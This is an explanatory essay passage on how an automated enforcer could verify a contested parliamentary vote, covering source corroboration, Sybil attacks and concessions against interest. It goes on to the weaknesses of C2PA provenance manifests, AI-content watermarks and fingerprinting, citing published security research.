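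A University of Washington lecture on the subject assumes that one attacker may control all *f* faulty machines, so the thresholds already allow for conspiracy. But *f* has to include everything one attacker could reach. If the clerk's office, the gazette and the feed share a contractor, one break-in can falsify all three. The enforcer would then need seven sources, or ten if it couldn't wait. The enforcer also has to count honest mistakes towards *f*, because the thresholds assume every source outside *f* is right.

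Castro and Liskov say that for machines to fail separately, each should have different software, a different operating system, and its own administrator and master password. Even that may not be enough, because programmers working separately tend to make similar mistakes, as *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), a review of their paper under the same title, points out. The separate administrator is the hardest requirement for public institutions to meet, because many of them answer to the same government.

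### One source under many names

These thresholds count sources, so an attacker who can create fake sources can defeat them. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* gave this attack its name. In the invented assembly, a president's staff could set up a dozen local news sites and three groups of parliamentary observers to report the false vote.

Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, examined whether computers that know nothing about one another could prevent one attacker from posing as many participants without relying on a trusted authority. One method is to set each identity a task that uses a lot of computing power. An attacker with ten times the power of the weakest honest participant can still pass as ten participants. If the identities do the task at different times, the attacker can reuse the same computers and create as many identities as it likes.

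Letting established identities vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem. If a newcomer needs five identities to vouch for it, an attacker who already has five accepted identities can admit any number of others. If honest participants coordinate their tests poorly, even an attacker with the power of one ordinary participant can gain multiple identities by taking different groups' tests at different times. With 100 honest participants and five needed to vouch for each newcomer, it could gain 20.

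Douceur concludes that large systems need some authority to certify that each identity belongs to a different participant. That authority may be hidden. Systems that tell machines apart by their internet addresses, for example, rely on whoever assigns them. An enforcer that counted every licensed newspaper as a separate source would similarly rely on the licensing office, and a president could add ten sources by licensing ten new newspapers the week before the vote.

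*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that, in practice, somebody has to check by hand or in person that nobody receives two identities, and the authority must also find and cancel stolen ones. This would be expensive for a worldwide network but feasible for an assembly whose 150 members already have distinct public identities and could each register a signing key in person at the start of the term. The enforcer should also set its list of news organisations and observers in advance, and let the opposition nominate some of them.

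### Statements against the speaker's interest

A report is stronger evidence if the person making it would have preferred it to be false. Suppose that an ally of the president would announce the amendment with probability 0.95 if it had passed and 0.5 if it hadn't, a likelihood ratio of 1.9. An opposition leader might concede with probability 0.6 if the amendment had passed, since some politicians never concede, and 0.01 if it hadn't, a ratio of 60. From the 30 per cent above, the ally's announcement would raise the probability to 45 per cent, and the concession would raise it to 96 per cent. These figures are invented, and the calculation holds only if the attacker controls neither speaker.

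American courts use the same reasoning in an exception to the rule against hearsay, which generally excludes statements made outside the trial. Colorado's version, quoted by Weisz (2024) in *CRE 804(b)(3)(B)*, covers statements so damaging to the speaker's money, property or legal position that a reasonable person would make them only if they believed them to be true. Losing a vote isn't one of the listed harms, but the same reasoning applies. Under an amendment to the federal version, in *Federal Rules of Evidence*, judges in some criminal cases must also consider any other evidence that supports or undermines the statement. An enforcer should likewise compare a concession with the rest of the record.

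Italy's referendum on judicial reform in March 2026 is a real example. Parliament had passed the reform in October 2025, but without the two-thirds majority that would have avoided a popular vote, according to Novinite's *Мелони призна поражение след референдума в Италия*. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni had urged people to vote "yes". Hindustan Times' *Meloni concedes defeat in Italian referendum on the judiciary* reported that she conceded with 78 per cent of ballots counted and about 54.1 per cent of them against the reform. Daily Sabah's *Meloni concedes referendum defeat, vows to press on despite setback* (2026) quoted her as writing, "The Italians have decided. And we respect this decision." Before the final figures came out, an enforcer would have had strong evidence that the constitutional change had failed.

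Colombia's presidential election in June 2026 was closer, with the preliminary count putting Abelardo de la Espriella about one percentage point ahead of Iván Cepeda. President Gustavo Petro said it was too early to name a winner. Xinhua's *Leftist candidate Cepeda concedes defeat in Colombia's presidential election* (2026) explains that only the official count, led by judges and electoral officials, is legally binding in Colombia. Cepeda conceded on the Wednesday after the vote, shortly before the official count ended.

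Alsema (2026), in *Ivan Cepeda concedes defeat in Colombia's presidential election*, reports that Cepeda accepted the result but alleged large-scale vote-buying and interference by the US government. An enforcer would have to treat these statements separately, because the concession is evidence of the outcome of the count, while the allegations bear on whether the election was lawful.

Meloni and Cepeda were responding to official figures and had not counted the votes themselves, so their concessions would not have exposed a false count that had fooled them too. The concessions do suggest that the people with the strongest motive to look for errors had not found enough to contest the result. A member who voted against abolishing the term limit is a better witness, because that member was in the chamber and knows at least that a vote took place.

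An opponent may concede in exchange for money or a ministerial post, in which case the concession is no longer against the opponent's interest. An attacker can also fake a concession, so the enforcer should confirm it with the opponent directly.

A denial is weaker evidence than a concession when it suits the person who makes it. The president's opponents would have a reason to deny a genuine vote to abolish the limit. A denial would count for much more if it came from a member of the president's own party whom the roll call lists as voting "yes". If the record shows exactly 100 votes in favour, one such denial would be enough to put the result in doubt, although a single member could lie or take a bribe to block a genuine amendment.

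### Physical traces

Copying a digital record takes almost no effort, but a physical event leaves traces in places that a forger may not know about or be able to reach. The farmers in Colorado altered the rain gauges, but they could not remove the other evidence of the storms.

A session of parliament leaves similar traces. Members travel to the capital, people outside photograph them arriving, and each might sign a sheet of paper that experts could examine later. Airline records might show that twelve members who supposedly voted "yes" were abroad. Such traces are most useful for disproving a vote that never took place. They would be less useful for exposing a false count from a real session, because the same members would have attended whether 90 or 100 of them voted "yes".

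### When the president can silence everyone

Corroboration is most difficult when the attacker is the incumbent government. A hacker must break into each source separately, whereas a president might arrest opposition leaders, take the broadcaster off the air and shut down the internet in one night. A frightened opponent might then concede a vote that never happened. If the enforcer knows such pressure is likely, it should treat the concession as little stronger evidence than an announcement from the president's ally.

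Threats are less useful for inventing a vote if the enforcer asks members for signed confirmations, because a president who could force 100 members to confirm an invented vote could probably have forced them to cast real ones. The confirmations would also stop a president from succeeding by corrupting only the clerk and the gazette.

The greater danger is that no official source reports a vote that the president lost, such as the assembly's decision to strip the presidency of its emergency powers. American courts may treat a missing entry in a record as evidence that something did not happen, if the organisation regularly recorded such things. This rule does not apply if the other side shows that the circumstances make the record untrustworthy, as a sudden shutdown surely would.

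The limit on agreeing reports applies to silence as well. If sources normally miss 5 per cent of real votes and three independent ones are silent, the odds that the amendment passed should fall by a factor of 6,859. But if there is a 2 per cent chance that the president would silence all three after a real vote, their silence can't lower the odds by more than a factor of 50. If the chance is 50 per cent, the limit is a factor of 2. When an incumbent has that much control, neither the official sources' reports nor their silence should change the enforcer's mind much.

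The federal rules also admit some out-of-court statements when a witness is unavailable, but not when the party offering them wrongfully caused the absence to prevent the witness from attending. An enforcer could similarly refuse to count silence in favour of a government that had caused it. It would still have to work out who had caused the silence, perhaps from the same few sources that remained online.

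Large numbers give the opposition some protection. If each of 50 opponents had a 5 per cent chance of getting a statement to the enforcer, and their chances were independent, the probability that at least one would succeed is about 92 per cent (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). But a national internet shutdown would make their chances strongly correlated, so members abroad, foreign embassies with observers in the gallery and a satellite link outside the government's control would give more protection than another dozen sources inside the country.

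## Signed provenance records and their weaknesses

A member could use a satellite link to send the enforcer a video of the vote, but the link would not show which camera filmed the video or whether anyone had changed it since. A file's recorded origin and editing history are called its provenance. Provenance can't establish that what the file shows is true.

The main provenance standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The standard defines a manifest, a signed block of provenance statements that accompanies an image, video, sound recording or document. Companies market manifests as Content Credentials.

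### From the camera to the enforcer

Suppose a camera that supports the standard films the invented assembly's vote on the term limit. Under C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, the process would go roughly as follows:

1. Software in the camera collects statements about the recording, such as the camera model, the time and the place.
2. It computes a hash of the video and adds it to the statements, which ties them to this file.
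3. It puts the hashes of all the statements into one record, called a claim, and signs the claim with a secret key. The camera's certificate accompanies the signature.
4. It may also get a timestamp, a signed statement from an outside authority that the signature existed at a certain time.
5. When an editor at the broadcaster trims the video, the editing software adds a second manifest with a new hash, a list of edits and a reference to the camera's manifest.
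6. The enforcer runs a validator, a program that recomputes the hashes, checks the signatures and timestamp, and traces each certificate to an issuer on a list of trusted ones.

Editing weakens the check because the trimmed video no longer matches the camera's hash, so the validator compares the file only with the last manifest. The validator can still verify the signature on the camera's manifest, but it relies on the editing software's record of later changes to the footage. An enforcer should therefore ask for the camera's original file and not rely on the broadcast version.

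Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, dated December 2025, added support for live video, for use in broadcasting and streaming. The sender signs the video in short, numbered segments, so a validator can detect when somebody has removed, replaced or reordered one. The same version covers plain text, the safest format for the amendment itself.

### What a valid result establishes

The specification grades manifests as well-formed, valid or trusted, and every trusted manifest is also well-formed and valid. Even when a manifest is trusted and the file is unchanged, many questions remain unanswered.

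| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | The protected parts of the file have not changed since the last signing | Whether the footage was false from the start |
| Signature | Somebody with the secret key signed these statements | Whether the statements are true and the signer had a right to the key |
| Certificate | A trusted issuer linked the key to a camera or program | Who was using the camera or program |
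| Timestamp | The signature existed at that time | When the camera filmed the scene |
| Edit history | The software recorded these edits | Whether it recorded every edit |

C2PA's guiding principles limit the specification to checking whether provenance statements are correctly formed, free from tampering and tied to the file. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* explains that C2PA does not check facts or look for signs of deepfakes.

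Since version 2.0 of the C2PA specification, from January 2024, C2PA's own trust list has covered issuers that certify hardware and software, not people or organisations. A trusted manifest could therefore show an enforcer that a certain make of camera signed the video, but not that the camera belonged to the assembly's broadcaster. A signer can add a statement of identity, but its reliability depends on a separate standard.

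Any issuer that meets C2PA's certificate policy can join its trust list (C2PA, 2025). The list held only 26 certificates when the blogger Sean Goedecke wrote about it. A short list is easier to supervise, but a president who could pressure just one issuer could get a false camera certified.

The enforcer could avoid this by registering the certificates of the assembly's cameras before any dispute and accepting official footage only if it is signed with one of them. The specification lets users keep a private list of signers they trust. The opposition should be able to register cameras too, because otherwise the government would control all the official footage.

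### Replaceable dates and unprotected data

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, April 2026, revised June 2026) is the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. Most of the team work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one works at the US National Security Agency. They examined the specification, several validators and C2PA's certification programme. They also built formal models, which are mathematical descriptions of a system that researchers can search for possible attacks. They advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

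A timestamp covers the record's signature but is not covered by it, so somebody can replace the timestamp in a finished file without breaking the signature. Researchers changed the date on an image this way, and validators displayed the new date without warning that it might not be the original.

An honest timestamp authority certifies only the current time, so a replacement timestamp would normally be later than the original. A later timestamp could still do harm if, for example, the assembly abolished the term limit an hour before the president's term ended. An opponent could replace the recording's timestamp with one from the next morning and argue that the vote came too late. A forger would need a dishonest authority or an authority's stolen key to make a late vote look early.

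The enforcer could reduce this risk by collecting the file promptly and keeping the first timestamp. A camera can also include the time from its own clock in the signed data, where nobody can alter it without the key. A gap of several hours between that time and the timestamp would be a warning, although the camera's clock could be wrong. Golaszewski and colleagues propose adding signed and timestamped statements to the manifest, which this attack could not alter.

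The second weakness is that the hash need not cover the whole file. C2PA lets signers exclude some parts so that private details, such as the place of filming, can be removed later. Google's Pixel 10 Pro stored a photo's location in an excluded part. The researchers changed the location, and a validator displayed the false one without detecting the change. Under the specification, a validator reports extra exclusions but does not reject the file because of them.

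In the invented assembly, somebody could film actors in a studio with such a phone and then change the recorded location to the parliament building. The enforcer could prevent this by ignoring all data in excluded parts, including the location.

Protecting every detail would create a different risk. A member who secretly filmed soldiers outside the chamber might need to remove the location and anything that identified the phone. According to World Privacy Forum, C2PA acknowledges in its own study of possible harms that governments might misuse the system. An enforcer that insisted on full details would lose evidence from witnesses who were afraid of the president.

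### Validators that disagree

A validator must support at least one version of the specification, but it may ignore features from versions it does not support. Two validators can therefore follow the rules and still treat the same manifest differently. Golaszewski and colleagues found images that one tool reported as valid and another as invalid. Tools also gave conflicting results about whether AI had generated an image.

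In a dispute over the term limit, each side could use whichever validator gave the result it wanted. The enforcer's designers should therefore choose one validator, version and trust list in advance. They should also test the validator on altered files, because certification offers less assurance than the word suggests.

C2PA opened a conformance programme in June 2025 to certify products. The Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) says the programme verifies that products and certificate issuers conform to the specification. Golaszewski and colleagues found that certification relied largely on companies' own reports. Nobody examined how the products worked or read their source code, and the programme set no security requirements for validators. The study covers version 0.1 of the programme, so C2PA may have tightened it since.

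Overall, the researchers conclude that C2PA achieves none of its security goals. According to the milder February abstract in UMBC Cyber Defense Lab's *Talk* (2026), C2PA makes changes to provenance statements detectable, but this is not enough to verify where a file came from.

The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to. According to the February abstract, the formal models showed that the signing software and the validator agree on the statements in a claim. Someone without a trusted key therefore can't change the statements unnoticed. The harsher verdict depends heavily on attackers with compromised keys, which validators may still accept.

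Neal Krawetz, one of the authors, runs a photo forensics service and has evaluated C2PA since 2021. Goedecke says he appears to lead the opposition to it. C2PA's own specification lets validators skip an online revocation check and lets signers leave parts of a file unprotected, so those two criticisms hold even if he is biased.

Some of the researchers' suggestions appeared in version 2.3 and in the Pixel 10 Pro. In their February abstract, they had objected that claims did not include version information. Version 2.3 lets a manifest include the version it follows, and lets software record which trust list it used to check earlier material. Both entries are optional, so they may not prevent contradictory results. Version 2.3 also extended exclusions to another method of hashing files. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns.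 C2PA does not appear to have published a reply to the study.

### An AI image with a valid signature

In August 2025, Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera. Adam Horshack, who owned one, soon found that a flaw in one shooting mode let him get a valid signature on an image that included unsigned material. Nikon suspended the signing service on 5 September without describing the problem, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025).

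Horshack then used the flaw to get a valid signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reported that the suspension only stopped new users from installing certificates. Nikon later said it would revoke every C2PA certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

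Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November 2025. Months later, they found that Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the signature on Horshack's AI image as valid, while Verifieddit, another certified validator, reported it as invalid. Neither tool showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate. Fstoppers' *What Is Truth in a Post-Photography World?* reports that Nikon had still not restored signing in early 2026.

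A validator can miss a revocation because the specification makes it optional to check a certificate's current status online with its issuer. This check can reveal to an observer which file somebody is validating. A validator that skips the check records the omission but does not reject the file for it. heise online's *Photo news* reported that several checking sites continued to accept the falsified Nikon images.

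The specification rules out lists of revoked certificates, the main alternative to individual queries, because downloading a full list from every issuer could take a long time. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that such lists would protect privacy better than queries. Download time would matter little to an enforcer that checked a few constitutional amendments a year, so it could require both a list and a query. But if it did, a government could delay verification of a genuine recording by blocking the issuer's server.

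Even strict checks would miss some forgeries. When software signs a file, it can check with the issuer that the certificate has not been revoked and store the response in the manifest. With that response and a trusted timestamp, the file can pass even if the issuer later revokes the certificate.

This rule would protect genuine footage from a hostile issuer. If the assembly stripped the president of the emergency powers and the government then revoked the certificate of the camera that filmed the vote, the recording could still pass verification. But the rule would also protect a forgery signed before anyone found the flaw.

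If a camera has a known flaw, the enforcer could distrust everything it signed since the flaw appeared. But the enforcer would then lose genuine recordings from that period, and a government could try to discredit an inconvenient recording by claiming that the camera was faulty. Footage from a second make of camera, with certificates from a different issuer, would make the enforcer less dependent on either camera.

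### Records that must last for decades

On 13 January 2025, Arizona's secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, announced a pilot to attach Content Credentials to his office's images. Truepic's *Fontes Promotes a Transparent Digital Environment on Opening Day* (2025) lists Microsoft and Truepic as partners. One image from the pilot passed validation that month. Golaszewski and colleagues report that it failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

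The researchers attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. Under the specification, a validator that finds a trusted timestamp checks whether the certificate was valid at that time, so the file can still pass after the certificate expires. Without a timestamp, the validator uses the current date and rejects the file once the certificate expires. A missing timestamp could explain the Arizona failure, but so could a change to a trust list or a fault in the validators.

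American law requires officials to keep certain election records for 22 months, so a certificate that lasts one year expires too soon. A constitutional amendment may matter for a century. If operators reloaded the original enforcer after twenty years, it might take an old recording's failed validation as a sign of forgery. It should distinguish an expired certificate from a file whose contents no longer match their hash, because only a hash mismatch indicates that the file has changed.

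An attacker could also cause the failure deliberately. Because the signature does not cover the timestamp, someone who controlled the archive could remove the timestamp and wait for the camera's certificate to expire. The recording would then fail verification even though no frame had been altered.

C2PA still accepts timestamps after the timestamp authority's certificate expires, and does not require validators to check whether that certificate has been revoked. A thief who obtained the authority's old key could therefore create timestamps for dates when the key was in use. If the thief also had an old camera key, they could forge a recording of a vote supposedly held twenty years earlier.

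C2PA also excludes attacks by quantum computers from its security analysis. If such computers could one day work out today's secret keys, old signatures would no longer be reliable evidence.

Since version 2.2, from May 2025, an archive can add a timestamp to an existing manifest, but only before the signing certificate expires. A later timestamp makes the validator reject the manifest. A sounder plan would be to validate the recording on the day of the vote, then give copies of the file, its hash and the full results to several institutions that the government doesn't control. The reloaded enforcer could then compare those copies instead of repeating a twenty-year-old certificate check.

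### Filmed screens and false statements

A genuine camera can film something false, and better software would not solve this problem. C2PA's security analysis gives the example of someone photographing a picture on a high-definition television. The camera correctly signs what came through the lens, but a viewer may believe it captured a real event.

In the invented assembly, a forger could make a synthetic video of the vote, show it on a large screen and film it with a registered camera. The manifest might contain no false statement, because the camera did record those images at that time. An attacker with access to the camera could also feed false images to its processor in place of those from the lens, another attack that C2PA acknowledges.

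The enforcer could make both attacks harder by requiring footage from several fixed cameras that the government and opposition had inspected together. A forger would then need to produce consistent fakes for every angle. Coded lighting in the chamber would also hinder a forger who did not know the code. Neither measure would help much if the president's staff controlled the cameras, the lamps and the building.

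A signer can also lie. Some statements in a manifest come from the camera's sensors, but people can write others. The specification distinguishes statements the signer created from those the software gathered elsewhere. The enforcer should heed this distinction, because a gathered statement may be no more reliable than an unsigned caption.

*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes research on attackers who replace a manifest with one containing different statements. A forger could take genuine footage of members voting on library opening hours and label it as the vote on the term limit. A deepfake detector would find no fakery because every frame would be real. If the enforcer accepted only signatures from registered cameras, it could detect the substitution from the new signature, unless the forger had stolen a registered camera's key.

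C2PA's security analysis starts by assuming that attackers do not have the secret keys, but recognises that they may try to steal them. It also considers attackers who misuse signing software or trick an issuer into giving them a certificate. A government that ran the official broadcaster could just have its staff sign a false recording.

### Files without a manifest

Most recordings that reached an enforcer would probably have no manifest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file remove it. C2PA does not prevent removal, and it acknowledged in an older guide that stripping such data was common industry practice, including at the *New York Times*. Even if the manifest survives, compressing the video changes the file so that it no longer matches the recorded hash.

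C2PA addresses this by keeping a copy of the manifest in a database. Software can find the copy through a hidden watermark or a fingerprint, which is a summary of the picture that stays similar after compression. But approximate matching is easier to exploit than exact hash matching. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* warns that an attacker can design a fake to match a genuine file's fingerprint, so that software links the fake to the genuine file's manifest. A file's watermark can also contradict its manifest.

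Adoption is growing from a small base. Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera with C2PA signing in October 2023, and Google's Pixel 10 has reached the certification programme's highest assurance level. Adobe includes the standard in its Creative Cloud programs, and some image generators attach manifests to their output. Browsers and online platforms are adding ways to check these manifests. The Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard, claims more than 6,000 members in *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, but that figure does not measure how many recordings carry a manifest.

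Public bodies and election observers have run pilots. Arizona ran one, and the Electoral Integrity Project's *Content Credentialed Media in Election Observation Missions* describes another, in which the Carter Center, an American organisation that monitors elections, tested several tools for signed photos and video. According to DigiCert (2026), which has a commercial interest in certificates, the European Union's AI Act and California's AI Transparency Act do not require C2PA but do increase pressure on organisations to disclose their use of AI.

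Access to signing could also be uneven. Fstoppers notes that only a few commercial issuers sell C2PA certificates and that independent photojournalists have no free or cheap alternative. In the invented assembly, the state broadcaster might have signed footage while opposition members had unsigned phone videos. World Privacy Forum warns that a missing manifest can count against a file. A president could call the opposition's genuine recordings fake because they were unsigned.

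How much a missing manifest should count depends on how the file arrived. Suppose 5 per cent of genuine recordings from social media still have a valid manifest, and 1 per cent of fakes have one. A missing manifest then barely changes the odds that a recording is genuine, multiplying them by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96.

On a direct feed from registered cameras, perhaps 99 per cent of genuine recordings would have a valid manifest, as would the same 1 per cent of fakes. A missing manifest would then cut the odds that a recording is genuine about a hundredfold. A valid one would multiply those odds by 99, raising the probability from 1 per cent to 50 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why the enforcer should investigate a missing manifest on the official feed and treat an unsigned phone video as ordinary evidence.

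## Watermarks and checks that combine several signals

Uploading a video to social media usually strips its manifest, but a watermark can survive because it is part of the picture or sound. An invisible watermark is a pattern of changes too small for people to notice but detectable by software. Companies that run image and video generators use watermarks mainly to label their output as AI-made. An automated enforcer could look for such a watermark in any recording of a vote, signed or not.

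### How software writes and reads a watermark

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's watermarking system, which had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. An encoder slightly alters the finished picture, and a decoder checks for the alterations without access to the unmarked original. The watermark can also carry a short message.

Pixel Seal, a watermarking program from Meta, hides a message of 256 bits. Its decoder reads 256 bits from any image, marked or not, and a checker counts how many match the expected message. About half should match by chance. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, the researchers counted a watermark as present if at least 75 per cent of the bits matched, or 192 of 256. Unmarked images matched 50.2 per cent on average and marked ones 99.9 per cent. If the readings from an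 unmarked image behave like independent coin tosses, the probability of 192 or more matches is

*P = Σ C(256, k) / 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶*, for *k* from 192 to 256.

A lower cutoff finds more damaged watermarks but flags more unmarked images. Gowal and colleagues compared systems at a cutoff that wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of unmarked images. Each company's watermark generally needs its own detector, so the risk of a false alarm grows with the number of companies checked. An enforcer that ran 100 detectors with that error rate on a genuine recording would have a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰), if their errors were independent.

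Text needs a different watermarking method, which Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026) explains. The generator uses a secret key to favour some words over equally suitable ones, and a detector with the key finds the bias. Light rewriting, or translation into another language and back, can erase the watermark. Short texts are also harder to check because they contain few word choices, and an amendment abolishing a term limit might be only one sentence long.

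### Why a missing watermark shows little

A watermark is good evidence that an AI system made or edited a file, because detectors rarely find one in an unmarked file. The event recorded may still be real, since a broadcaster might have used AI to clean up the sound.

If an enforcer finds no watermark in a recording, the recording may be genuine, or the forger may have used a generator that adds no watermark, removed the watermark, or damaged it by compressing the file. The enforcer may also have run the wrong detector. A survey cited in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* found that only 38 per cent of AI image generators had adequate watermarking.

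Suppose that 30 per cent of fake recordings carry a watermark the enforcer can detect, and that 0.1 per cent of genuine ones appear to carry one. Finding a watermark then multiplies the odds that a recording is fake by 300. Finding none multiplies the odds that it is genuine by only 0.999/0.7, or about 1.4. If the probability that it is genuine was 1 per cent before the check, it rises to about 1.4 per cent.

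### Removal and false insertion

A watermark that survives ordinary handling may still fail against a deliberate attack. Gowal and colleagues report that their watermark withstands common changes such as compression, but they call perfect security impossible and aim to make the main attacks difficult and expensive. Expense would deter a president trying to stay in office less than it would deter a prankster. *MarkNull* (2026) reports that advanced attacks defeated SynthID's image watermark, though it tested only 20 images. Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication* cites other research that removed nearly all watermarks from images and audio with little loss of quality.

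An attacker can also add a watermark to a genuine recording to make it look AI-made. Microsoft considers it difficult, but not impossible, to copy a watermark from one file to another. If the copy succeeded, the detector would read a valid identifier that belonged to a different file. An attacker who can freely submit files to a detector may also learn enough from its results to imitate or remove the watermark. Microsoft therefore recommends extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before a company opens its detector to the public.

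### The EU's marking duties

European law now pushes companies to open their detectors. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect their origin. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026).

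*EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* (Hamit, 2026) reports that fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Material made before 2 August needs no label. A separate rule requires professional users to label the deepfakes they publish.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission says about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. Signatories must use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark for most images, audio and video. Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough for text. IPTC (2026), a standards body for news media, says that only C2PA currently meets the Code's description of signed metadata.

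Some of the Code's other terms would help an enforcer:

- Signatories must offer detectors, generally free of charge, and let users download a signed result with the file's hash and the time of the check.
- A company that replaces its detector must ensure that the new one still reads old marks, which would matter to an enforcer reloaded after twenty years.
- By 2 February 2027, signatories must adopt some means of making their detectors work together, which could spare an enforcer from trying them one by one.

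Signatories to the Code must test their marks against removal and copying, but they can use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. The Code also encourages limits on how often people can query a detector, which partly addresses Microsoft's concern about public access.

The law should increase the share of casual fakes that carry a watermark. It will have less effect on a forger who runs an unmarked open model on a private computer, or a government that builds its own. Even if 80 per cent of fakes had a detectable watermark, a recording with a 1 per cent chance of being genuine would still have only about a 5 per cent chance after a check found no watermark. A fake made to forge a constitutional amendment would probably be among the 20 per cent without one.

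### Fingerprints and Microsoft's 60 combinations

Fingerprinting leaves the recording unchanged. Software reduces the picture to a coarse version and computes a short value from it, so that similar pictures give the same or nearly the same value. If someone has already stored the original's fingerprint in a database, an enforcer could use an altered recording's fingerprint to find the original.

A picture's fingerprint stays similar after compression, but it can also stay the same after a small edit that changes the picture's meaning. The number on a voting display, for example, takes up little of the frame, so altering it might not change the fingerprint. Two unrelated pictures can also share a fingerprint. Microsoft therefore wants a person to review possible matches, and under the EU's Code a fingerprint alone is not a sufficient mark.

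Microsoft's January 2026 study examined what a checker could conclude by combining manifests, watermarks and fingerprints. It assumed that an online service had created and signed the file in a secure data centre and stored the file's manifest, watermark identifier and fingerprint in linked databases. Allowing for attacks and technical faults, the study listed 60 combinations of results.

| Confidence | Combinations | What the checker has |
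|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | An exact copy of the signed file |
| Low | 10 | A watermark that leads to a stored manifest, but a file that differs from the signed one |
| Lowest | 18 | A fingerprint match, with no usable manifest or watermark |
| None | 12 | No usable result from any method |

High confidence comes through two routes:

1. The file has a valid manifest attached, and its contents match the manifest's hash. This accounts for 16 of the 20 combinations.
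2. The attached manifest is missing or doesn't match, but a watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash does match the file. This accounts for the other four.

Both routes depend on an exact hash match. In the second, the watermark only helps the checker find the right manifest. A compressed copy from social media would fail both, even if its watermark was intact.

Microsoft expects most files to have no provenance information until C2PA is more common, so the 20 combinations don't mean that a third of recordings would pass. "High confidence" means only that the file and the signer's statements about it have not changed. Microsoft says a conventional offline camera can't provide high-confidence provenance, because its owner may be able to tamper with the signing software. Cameras in a debating chamber would therefore need protected hardware.

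Microsoft also expects that advanced attackers, such as nation states, can undermine even the best current versions of all three methods. The company helped found C2PA, so it has little reason to exaggerate this weakness. A president who controlled the state's security services would be such an attacker, so agreement among the three methods could not settle whether a vote took place.

### One recording, two reversals

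Some attacks exploit how people read the results of technology that is working correctly. Microsoft calls these reversal attacks because they make authentic media look synthetic or synthetic media look authentic.

Suppose the invented assembly votes 90 to 60 to abolish the term limit, ten votes short. An opposition member has a genuine recording of the presiding officer announcing the result. The president wants the enforcer to reject this recording and accept a false one.

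To discredit the opposition's genuine recording, the president's staff use an AI editing tool to remove a glass of water from the rostrum in a copy. The tool accurately records the use of AI in a manifest and adds its watermark. The staff then circulate the edited copy as proof that the opposition's recording is AI-made. A checker that reports only "AI-generated or modified" would support their false claim.

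Microsoft's remedy is to show where the edit occurred and, if possible, a thumbnail of the original. The enforcer could then see that the missing glass had no bearing on the announcement. The enforcer should also record the hash of the file it checked with every result, because a correct verdict on the edited copy proves nothing about the original.

To produce the opposite reversal, the staff use AI to change "ninety" to "a hundred" in the same recording. They remove the AI tool's manifest and watermark, then sign the file as camera footage with a stolen certificate. A checker would find a valid manifest and no sign of AI.

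An up-to-date list of trusted signers can stop this attack only if somebody has noticed and reported the theft. If the president's staff run an authorised camera themselves, nobody will report a theft. The enforcer's best protection would then be the genuine recording, which shows the same moment with a different number. The president gains more by using both attacks, because the first removes the evidence that would expose the second.

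### Valid manifests on AI images

A forger may not need to steal a certificate. C2PA doesn't require signers to disclose that AI made a picture, so a manifest can omit this and still be valid. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* describes what happens when the picture's watermark contradicts such a manifest.

The researchers generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, a publicly available model, and gave each a Pixel Seal watermark. They signed one set of copies with an honest manifest that disclosed the AI model, and another set with a manifest that mentioned only editing in a photo program. They submitted one image to the Content Credentials Verify website with each manifest. The site described the image as AI-generated when it had the honest manifest and as human-edited when it had the other. It did not check for the watermark, and its only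 warning was that it didn't recognise the certificate's issuer.

The researchers' solution was a joint check that reads the manifest and the watermark and looks for contradictions. They tested it on seven sets of 500 images:

- one with neither signal
- one with only a watermark
- one with a watermark and an honest manifest
- four with a watermark and a misleading manifest, three of them after compression, cropping or a simulated screenshot.

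The check classified all 3,500 images correctly, including the 2,000 with contradictory signals. Even the worst-affected image matched 90.2 per cent of the watermark's bits.

The perfect score came from an easy test. The researchers used only still images, a single watermark system and certificates they had signed themselves, and they controlled the marking and the detection. No attacker tried to remove the watermark. A successful removal would have left a valid manifest with nothing to contradict it.

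All the images were AI-made, including the 500 with neither signal. The check counted as correct on those 500 because it reported finding nothing, although it had no way to detect that they were synthetic. Because the test included no real photographs, it also can't show how often the check would wrongly cast doubt on genuine footage.

The joint check still corrects a weakness in Microsoft's procedure, which stops once an attached manifest validates and so would miss a contradictory watermark.

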